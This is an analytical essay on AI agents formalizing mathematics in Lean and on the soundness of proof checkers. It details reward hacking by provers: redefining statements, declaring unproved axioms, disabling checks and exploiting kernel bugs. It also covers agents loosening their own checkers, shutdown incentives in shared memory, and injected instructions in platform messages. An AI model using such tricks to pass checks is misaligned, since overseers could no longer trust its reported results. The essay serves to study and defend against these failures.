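Anthropic's agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Columbia group of Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. Prove2Me stores each theorem separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after posting it. An agent can prove a theorem outright, or it can post what Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, which relies on other statements on the platform, including unproved ones. Lean accepts a proof-sketch if the theorem follows from those statements.

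Their main example is a theorem about cubes. Choose one more than half of the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube. Some chosen corner then has at least √*n* chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, for instance, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two chosen neighbours. The proof uses a matrix *A*<sub>*n*</sub> with a row and a column for each corner, and a smaller matrix *B* that keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners. Let λ<sub>*k*</sub> be the *k*th largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and let Δ be the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has. Then

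$$\sqrt n=\lambda_{2^{n-1}}(A_n)\;\le\;\lambda_1(B)\;\le\;\Delta$$

The equality and the two inequalities are separate lemmas. Three agents can prove them at the same time, without compiling the main theorem or reading each other's files. When the last lemma is proved, the platform marks the main theorem as proved.

In general, Prove2Me counts a statement as proved once one of its accepted proofs relies only on proved statements. Aristotle's proof search at the olympiad followed the same rule, with tactics in place of proof-sketches and goals in place of lemmas. But one program ran Aristotle's search and decided where to look next, whereas on Prove2Me the agents decide.

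An agent picks an open statement from the edge of the graph, searches the platform's plain-English descriptions for results it can reuse, and submits a proof, a disproof or a sketch that splits the statement further. Agents post progress and warnings in a discussion channel. During the work on the cube theorem, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent later disproved. The first agent then posted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition, and the proof succeeded.

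The Fermat agents also kept a shared plan that rated the remaining steps as taking days, weeks or months. The ratings were often poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the rest of the argument for one major ingredient, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, was rated at one to three weeks. The agents finished it that evening. Another step, rated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an agent found that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. The agents also underestimated steps. One had rated a lemma at days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a result the project rated at months.

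DAPLab takes the project as evidence that the environments agents work in "matter as much as the models themselves". The contrast with the failed attempts suggests that the platform helped a lot. But Anthropic doesn't say whether those attempts used the same model or a comparable amount of computing, and the people drawing this conclusion designed the platform. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own smaller projects, saying they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models.

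### Who wrote and checked the statements

In an ordinary Prove2Me project, the person who proposes it must confirm each of the most important statements before the agents start. So that people who can't read Lean can do this, a separate agent translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and the proposer compares the translation with the source.

The Fermat run left much more to the agents. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote all the other statements, and usually checked that each was true before trying to prove it.

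This was a reasonable division of labour because the final theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so little in it can be mistranslated. The objects in the intermediate statements are much harder to define correctly, but a bad definition there can't weaken the final theorem. If an agent defines a modular form wrongly, either the wrong version still supports the next step, or the next step can't be proved.

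False statements do waste time, and the agents' reviews were far from perfect. On the last evening, another agent objected to a lemma that a Claude reviewer had passed. The lemma involved two maps that become equal when their results are multiplied by a whole number *r*, and the reviewer had concluded that the maps themselves must be equal. This doesn't follow, because multiplying can turn different values into the same one. For example, 3 and 9 both double to 6 on a twelve-hour clock. The reviewer found its mistake when it rechecked the argument, and decided to post a correction.

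A few hours earlier, an agent writing a different statement had made a similar mistake and noticed it without help. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so approval of a lemma by ten copies is weaker evidence than approval by ten mathematicians. The kernel limits the damage, because a false lemma still can't be proved even if every reviewer accepts it.

### Eleven days, six billion tokens

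The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Dozens of agents worked on it in parallel, using Claude Code and an internal general-purpose model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times as many as Claude's August work on the zeros of the zeta function. That is around 460 tokens per line of the final proof. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts.

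People wrote no Lean beyond the statement of the goal. Anthropic describes Peng's mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A Jacobian is a geometric object that the proof needs. Such a message contains no proof, but knowing which object to build first takes a good understanding of the whole argument. A human reviewer also commented on which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, and people abandoned the failing setup and chose a new one. The agents followed three mathematicians' exposition of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files, with credit, from Buzzard's project and an earlier one.

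The last open statement was proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and within seconds the platform marked the theorem as proved. When a staff member asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that the honest description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The caution was justified because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements it relies on. Two proofs that each relied on the other's statement would both compile without establishing either one, so the recheck had to rule out circular reasoning as well as errors. Anthropic recompiled every theorem outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built the whole proof as a single Lean project. Comparator, the tool from Lean's developers, confirmed that the statement was the intended one. Nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own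 kernel, also accepted the proof.

Buzzard, who reviewed it, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and thought that such proofs were now robust enough to build on. Claude's assessment, which Anthropic asked for about two weeks later, was more critical. The famous theorems inside the proof are restricted versions that cover only the cases the proof uses. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files.

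### The Stacks Project

Axiom Math's agents had even more freedom to choose their work. In November 2026 the company announced that it had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects that Johan de Jong of Columbia began in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Ashvin Swaminathan, of Axiom's technical staff, said that the company imposed a loose hierarchy but didn't dictate what each agent did. "The agents were finding tasks for themselves", he said, including work they could do in parallel.

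Numina Fuse moved in the same direction during 2026. Asher and colleagues began with a fixed sequence of agents that waited for human review at each stage. They ended with a coordinating agent that starts specialists and parallel copies on its own.

A reference library is harder to check than a single theorem. The intermediate definitions in the Fermat proof don't need to be faithful, but people use a library's definitions and theorems directly, and the kernel can't check whether any of them matches the original. In an audit of AI-generated mathematics that Chen and colleagues cite, only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. The audit covered other systems, so the figure may not apply to Axiom's. Mehta reports that an in-house Lean expert initially taught the agents good taste, but doesn't say who compared the finished statements with the book, how long the agents ran, how many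 there were or how much the work cost.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project meant translating mathematics that people already understood. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including him, had understood before. Claude's August result had shown that at least two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, but Anthropic acknowledged that this did not resolve the hypothesis.

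The Japanese news page HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives a timeline from Alpöge's four-page announcement. He and Claude began working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October. They made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods, and reached a more general version of the hypothesis the next day. Alpöge chose which directions to explore, while Claude proposed and developed mathematical arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of Claude's suggestions, which set the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics.

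He published the argument as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. No person could have typed that in six weeks, so Claude must have written nearly all of it. Press coverage has focused on the mathematics and the checks, with little about the tools Claude had or how many copies were working. The project may resemble the Fermat run, but there is little evidence for that.

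The checking took about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof, in a joint declaration that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, endorsed it. Because Lean's own checker can contain errors, the volunteers also ran other checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers also confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis.

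Andrew Sutherland of MIT repeated the checks independently. All the files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function the wider conjecture includes, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and has drafted a guide to the methods for other mathematicians.

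So there is little doubt that the proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. In August, James Maynard had seen "no pathway" to the hypothesis from the methods Claude used then. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was "super excited", though he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

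| Project | Source of the mathematics | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bandit Algorithms*, by six agents on Prove2Me | A textbook | 151,000 | 13 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A published proof | 13 million | 11 days |
| Stacks Project | An online reference work | About 16 million | Not given by Mehta |
| Riemann hypothesis | A new proof | 17.4 million | About six weeks |

The way people checked the Riemann proof also matters to the case for a prover's safety, because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. Dozens of people compiled this library, presumably on their own machines. The volunteers took the risk seriously enough to run the checkers on an inert export, which contains the proof but none of the source code. Someone still has to compile the source to produce that export. Nobody has reported anything malicious in the files, and anyone checking them can compile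 them inside a sandbox.

### Budgets and endings for a team

The five conditions can apply to one agent or to the whole team, and they can hold for the team while failing for each agent in it. Let *G* stand for everything the agents share: the statements, the proofs, the plan and the messages. When *k* agents each take a step, agent *i*'s proof state *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and the shared record change like this:

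$$(s_i,\,G)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(T(s_i,G,a_i),\;H(G,a_1,\dots,a_k)\big)$$

Each agent's action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> now changes something that the other agents read and act on, so a single agent's actions are no longer closed. The team's actions could still be closed if *G* were the only thing the agents could change outside their own proof states.

An agent can also get other agents to work on its task. Suppose it has ten attempts left at a lemma, each with a 2% chance of success. Alone, it has an 18% chance of proving the lemma. If it posts the lemma and ten other agents make ten attempts each, the chance rises to 89%. Prove2Me exists to make this possible, and a good team should put more effort into a lemma that everything else depends on. But the agent gets this help by convincing other agents that its lemma matters, so influence over others becomes useful, which it never was for AlphaProof.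 That influence is fairly harmless here because the agents are copies of the same model with the same goal. If developers rewarded each agent in such a team for the proofs it completed, training could teach agents to compete for one another's attention.

Anthropic reports how many tokens the team of agents used, but not whether the total was capped or whether agents could start more agents. Some limits do seem to have been loose. Lean normally stops working on a piece of code after a certain amount of computation, but a line in the file can change that limit. About 11,700 of the 60,474 files in the Fermat proof set their own limits, some at up to 2,000 times the default and some with no limit. Human authors raise this limit too, and it applies to Lean's checking, not the model's thinking. Still, the agents that wrote these files were setting how much computation Lean could use to check them.

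The bounded-run condition is met a little better. The Fermat run ended when the theorem was proved, and Anthropic describes no attempt by the agents to prolong it. But within the run, an agent that reached the end of its context left behind statements, proofs and messages that the next agent could start from. That gives an agent a reason to prepare for work it won't do itself, which the condition was meant to exclude.

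Shared memory also reduces what an agent loses by being switched off. In the earlier arithmetic, stopping a prover after 10 of its 30 attempts at an ordinary theorem cut its chance of success from 45% to 18%. If another agent picks up its notes and makes the remaining 20 attempts, the chance goes back to 45%. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding shutdown as long as the project continues. Any remaining incentive is to keep the whole project from being interrupted, and the project depends on the platform staying up and the computing being paid for. A developer who wants to stop the work has to stop all the processes, because stopping one makes little difference.

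Stopping the work is simple enough when one company runs every agent. On the public version of Prove2Me, different people bring their own agents and accepted statements stay available to later projects, so no single user can end the work. In a small experiment at Anthropic, agents on three personal subscriptions worked together entirely through the platform and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

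The agents, at least, seem to have chosen tasks that served the goal. They proved about 30,300 statements during the Fermat run, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, or more than 97%. This is good evidence against serious drift from the goal, but the count leaves out statements that agents posted and never proved, and any work that never reached the platform.

### Network access and unrequested actions

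Anthropic's two accounts describe only part of what the Fermat agents had access to. The agents ran on software based on Claude Code, which can run shell commands, and they read from and wrote to Prove2Me. As the proof neared completion, one agent planned to check the final theorem's status every ten seconds. Some agents could also write to staff. Neither account states whether the agents could reach other websites, whether they used an isolated copy of the platform, or how Anthropic confined the machines they ran on. One excerpt shows an agent trying to reconstruct a condition in Wiles's paper from memory, with question marks where it was unsure. It may not have had access to the paper, or it may not have looked for it.

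The public version of Prove2Me is an open system. It requires an agent with a shell, and users set it up by telling the agent to fetch a page from the platform's website and follow the instructions there. The agent then reads text written by other people's agents. Chen and colleagues expect some submissions to be malicious and don't settle how the platform should reject them. Lean rejects false proofs, but it doesn't check the English descriptions and messages, where someone would put an instruction meant for another agent.

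Neither account of the Fermat run mentions an agent doing something it wasn't asked to do, and neither describes a search for such behavior. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, which cover mathematics and milestones. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than thirty years to get through six billion tokens, so a developer would have to rely on automated monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used any. Mehta's report on the Stacks Project doesn't cover network access or unrequested actions either.

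Outside mathematics, long-running agents exceeded their limits in 2026. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both published reports on OpenAI agents that broke into an outside company's systems while working on scored cybersecurity tasks.

Those agents had a very different task from proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so their behavior doesn't show that a team of provers would do the same. But it does make it less reassuring when nothing is reported about how the agents in a proof project behaved. A developer could restore much of the old safety argument for the team as a whole by running a private copy of the platform in a sandbox with no other network access, capping the total number of tokens, and deciding afterwards what to keep from the shared record. Anthropic may have done some of this. A public platform can't be isolated this way, because it is meant to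 let anyone with an agent join.

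## When a prover passes the check without proving the theorem

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, so mathematicians' confidence in it rests almost entirely on checking software. The reward that trains most provers comes from similar software. The case for a prover's safety depends on this check being sound, meaning that only a valid proof of the intended statement can pass. Soundness can fail in four ways.

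| What goes wrong | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't say what its author meant | A contradiction in the assumptions makes the theorem trivial | Expert reading, translation back into English, attempts to disprove the statement |
| The prover alters the statement or a definition behind it | A redefined symbol turns a hard claim into an easy one | Comparison with a locked copy |
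| A trick in the Lean code gets a false or incomplete proof past the compiler | A gap appears without the usual warning | A list of the axioms used, and a second check outside the program that compiled the file |
| Lean itself contains an error | The kernel accepts a proof of something false | Other checkers, written independently |

When a statement is mistranslated, Lean and the prover may both work perfectly and still prove the wrong theorem, and a long search tends to find any shortcut the mistake creates. Catching such mistakes takes judgment, which developers often leave to language models. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. In its system, two models vote on whether each formal statement matches the English problem. The team also found that some official benchmark statements didn't seem to match their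 problems, and replaced them with versions its own prover had written. An accidentally easier replacement would raise the prover's score, so the results depend partly on how faithful those replacements are.

### A prover that learned to cheat

Meituan's prover has 560 billion parameters and can compile a proof, read Lean's messages and try again. Around the 80th step of its reinforcement learning, the pass rate on the training problems jumped. The team was suspicious and looked at the proofs.

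The prover earned its reward if Lean accepted the file and the target theorem matched the one the developers had set. It was allowed to edit everything around the theorem, because legitimate proofs often need extra lemmas, definitions and library imports. It learned to use this freedom to make the theorem trivial or to keep Lean from checking it properly.

Wang and colleagues sorted the tricks into nine patterns. Five of them change what the theorem means. The prover replaces the statement, redefines a concept it uses, alters an earlier definition it depends on, changes how Lean interprets a symbol in it, or adds a hidden assumption. The other four interfere with the checking instead. The prover ends the file early, declares an unproved claim as an axiom, changes Lean's syntax, or switches off a safety check.

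To detect these patterns, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a Lean file into its grammatical parts and compares them with the original problem. The team added this program to the reward and restarted training from step 80. The table compares the two versions of the prover on 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Flawed reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
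| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The file also contains no cheating pattern | 286 | 499 |

Under the flawed reward, 713 of the 999 apparent successes (71%) contained a cheating pattern. The test for a matching theorem caught only four files, as one would expect, because it was already part of the reward and training had favoured the tricks that got past it.

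The repaired reward also produced 499 apparently genuine proofs, compared with 286 before the repair. The cheating version may still have been able to find the others, but its reward gave it less incentive to do so.

The repair didn't remove all the cheating, since the new program still flagged 203 (29%) of the 702 files that passed the older tests. Some of these may be false alarms, because several of the flagged features have honest uses. Mathematicians routinely introduce new notation, and Meituan's own search method declares already-proved lemmas as axioms to save space in the model's context. A checker therefore needs a list of the axioms the developers allow.

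### Why the cheating spread so fast

A simple model of training can explain both the sudden jump and the cheating that remained. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is either honest, with a probability *h* of success, or uses a trick that always passes. Let *x* be the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones. If each training step makes a behavior more common according to its average reward, then

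$$x_{t+1}=x_t\,e^{\eta(1-h)}$$

where η is the speed of learning. With invented values of *h* = 0.3 and η = 0.5, and a model that starts by using the trick in 1% of its attempts, training goes like this:

| Training step | Attempts that use the trick | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% |
| 5 | 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% |
| 15 | 66% | 76% |
| 20 | 92% | 94% |

The trick is hard to notice for several steps, and then it takes over. It spreads fastest on problems the model can't solve honestly. If the model could prove a theorem in 90% of its honest attempts, the ratio would grow only a seventh as fast in each step.

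If the developers repair the reward so that a detected trick earns nothing, the same as a failed proof, each step multiplies the ratio by *e*<sup>−η*h*</sup>. For a theorem the model never proves honestly, *h* is zero and the ratio doesn't shrink, because cheating and honest failure earn the same. This may be why some of the cheating by Meituan's prover survived the repair, though the restarted version also had only 16 steps to unlearn it.

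A developer could score detected cheating below honest failure. That would lower the ratio even on impossible problems, but it would also favour any trick the detector misses.

### Proofs that compile with a hidden gap

Even a small model that writes a whole proof without tools can find an exploit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's developers reported in 2025 that the model sometimes exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0, in which a certain tactic could leave a gap in the proof without the usual `sorry` warning.

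In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang found that such proofs still got through in the newer version 4.15.0 (*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*). They were testing a search method that writes plans in ordinary language and has the prover attempt proofs based on each plan. The method scores a plan by adding a language model's rating to the share of those attempts that compile, and it never shows the prover Lean's error messages. Their evaluation software compiled each proof and looked for `sorry`, but some of DeepSeek's proofs passed both tests with a gap still in them.

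Lean records each such gap by filling it with a special axiom called `sorryAx`, and it can list every axiom a finished theorem depends on. Vamshi and Yang requested this list for every proof that compiled, from three provers on four benchmarks. The only compiled proofs that depended on `sorryAx` came from DeepSeek's model on Putnam problems. The table shows how many of 659 problems the model appeared to solve before and after the audit.

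| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the budget for independent attempts added one real solution and four false ones. The search found more real proofs, but at both budgets about four in ten of its apparent successes were false. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search may have brought out more of a behavior the model already had, but they don't claim that it caused the exploits.

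Extra attempts can make a weak check less reliable. If each attempt has a probability *h* of giving a real proof and *e* of giving a false one that passes, then the chance that an accepted proof is real is

$$\frac{h}{h+e}$$

Suppose *e* is 0.001. For the ordinary theorem in the earlier arithmetic, with *h* = 0.02, an accepted proof is real 95% of the time. For the very hard theorem, with *h* = 0.0001, it is real only 9% of the time. A long run that continues until something passes will probably return a false proof of the hard theorem. An open problem therefore needs a much better check than a practice problem, and most long runs are on open problems.

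The exploit was also narrow. On 200 physics problems, the DeepSeek model produced the suspicious pattern for only one, and none of the attempts containing it compiled. Vamshi and Yang think the model didn't know enough about physics in Lean to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs. The exploit looks more like a habit that happened to earn reward than an understanding of how the checker could fail.

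### Errors in Lean itself

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two errors in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the error added little danger.

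The second error was more serious, and it came to light through a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 3, repeating the rule gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published the Lean "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it claimed that some number never reaches 1 without giving one.

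When Kumar looked into objections, he found that the same method made Lean accept a plainly false statement, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a few lines and reported the error on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

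Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Kumar's proof had also passed Nanoda, the independent checker. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) explain that Nanoda didn't have the kernel's error but had an unrelated one, which its developers had only just repaired, and that Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, since an honest proof is very unlikely to run into an error in each, but they protect less well against someone who studies both and designs a proof to fool them.

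The error also got past Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The American government's public database of software vulnerabilities now lists the kernel flaw (NVD, *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*), so software maintainers can treat it like any other security hole.

A third error came to light after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a tiny false proof of the same theorem, which Lean appeared to accept. The firm found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. A built-in function for handling text gave one result according to its definition and another when Lean compiled and ran it. This mismatch is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

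This error was in the compiled code, not the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers fixed the most dangerous part about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. The false proof's list of axioms showed that it relied on `native_decide`, the tactic that Lean users had worried about in Aristotle's olympiad proofs. Those proofs predate the fix, but the flaw probably doesn't affect them, since the faulty function handles text and the olympiad problems concern numbers.

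Apart from Kumar's disproof, Lean's notes on the two July versions name no published proof that relied on either kernel error. Others may have, but an honest proof is unlikely to have done so by accident, because each exploit needed a program built to mislead the kernel. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses version 4.33.1, which includes both kernel repairs but not the repair to the text function. The text function's flaw can't have helped the proof, because its axiom list shows no use of `native_decide`.

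### Locking the statement and rechecking the proof

The checks on the Riemann proof used most of the available defences. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two tools then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves. Such tools compare compiled theorems, in which every symbol points to a particular definition, so they detect a redefined symbol even if the two statements are written identically.

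The comparison is useful only if Mathlib's definitions are the real ones. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. Nanoda checked the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a model related to the one that wrote most of the proof also helped to verify it. Its involvement is not a serious weakness, because the verdict did not depend on the model's opinion. The model only had to start standard programs whose results other people could reproduce, and dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

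SafeVerify, an open-source tool, applies the same approach to ordinary submissions. It compares a compiled submission with a compiled reference file whose proofs are missing, rejects any axiom that isn't on an approved list, and rechecks the proofs with the kernel. This should catch all nine of Meituan's patterns, because each one leaves a changed statement, an extra axiom, or no valid theorem under the right name. Meituan's program examines the source code instead. That is presumably faster, which matters when thousands of files must be checked during training, but it relies more on the developers having thought of the tricks in advance.

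None of these comparisons can catch a kernel error, since the statement and the axioms may both look right. Developers need other checkers to find one. Lean Kernel Arena scores each checker on how many valid proofs it accepts and how many invalid ones it rejects. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* lists an experimental checker that skips some comparisons to save time. This checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. Its perfect score on the invalid proofs is reassuring, but the test covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include.

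Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, argues that the real solution is a checker with a proof of its own correctness. He had just finished writing one, called con-leche, when Alpöge released his proof, and the volunteers used the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in the arena. A verified checker still depends on the program that checked its proof and on the computer it runs on, but an invalid proof that got past all the others would be much less likely to get past it.

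The checkers also have to be out of the prover's reach, because code in a Lean file can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. It is safer to export the proof and check it elsewhere, as the volunteers did, with software the prover never touched.

This becomes more important if developers let an agent rewrite its own code, for instance to improve its prompts or its search method. The developers want a version whose proofs score well on the original check. If the agent can edit the check too, they will get whichever version scores highest on its own check, and loosening the check is often the easiest way to raise that score. The agent needn't intend to cheat. It might remove a slow test so that its runs finish sooner, and the change would survive because its score went up.

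The remedy is a fixed runtime, a small program that the agent can't edit. It holds the locked statements, compiles each submission in a clean environment, runs the independent checkers and records the score. The agent can change how it searches for a proof, but not the criteria for accepting one.

### Exploiting a reward and seeking power

These cases look like ordinary exploitation of a flawed reward, not the pursuit of some goal beyond the proof. In Meituan's prover, cheating spread while it earned reward and declined after the team repaired the check. DeepSeek's prover repeated one pattern where it happened to work. Neither team describes its prover trying to obtain more computing power, influence its developers or avoid being switched off.

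But that absence means little, because these provers could only submit Lean code. Their behavior shows what models learn from training on a flawed check, but it is poor evidence of what a similar model would do if it could do more than that.

Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, "only publicity stunts". He was discussing agents that might search for an error in the checker because that is easier than proving the theorem. Nobody asked the DeepSeek model to use the bug it used, but that case is different because the model was not an agent and the bug was in the software around the kernel. The model did not have to search for a bug or know that it was using one.

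Current systems can already find new errors when asked, as the discoveries by Hulin and Trail of Bits show. Whether a prover would look for one unasked depends on its disposition, which reinforcement learning can change. If training rewards a model for a false proof it found by accident, the model learns to repeat the trick. If exploring the checker's code also led to more accepted proofs, training would reward that too.

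File and code access give a prover more ways to exploit a flawed check. In the earlier model, the prover's reward depended only on the proof state *s*. If the prover can pass by interfering with the checker, the reward is *R*(*s*, *w*), where *w* is the world outside the proof, including the checker's files. A prover with closed actions can exploit this only through flaws it can reach by writing a proof. With a shell, the world develops as *U*(*w*, *a*), so the prover's actions can change *w*, which its reward depends on. The prover then has an incentive to act outside the proof, even though its only goal is to have the proof accepted.

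Such a prover might edit the reference statement, replace a compiled library file, change the checker's settings or write to the record of scores. It could read the checker's source code to look for bugs and, with web access, find reports of unfixed ones. Permission to change those files would help with almost any theorem it couldn't prove, so this is a small, mundane example of instrumental convergence that requires no interest in money or survival.

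A developer can remove most of the incentive by keeping the checker on another machine and sending it only the finished proof. AutoformBench nearly does this by copying the agent's proof files into a fresh workspace for grading. Chow's missing theorem, which was probably his own mistake, shows why the theorem statement should come from the developer's copy too. With both precautions, a prover with a shell has roughly the same opportunities to cheat as one that can only write Lean, but is better equipped to find them.
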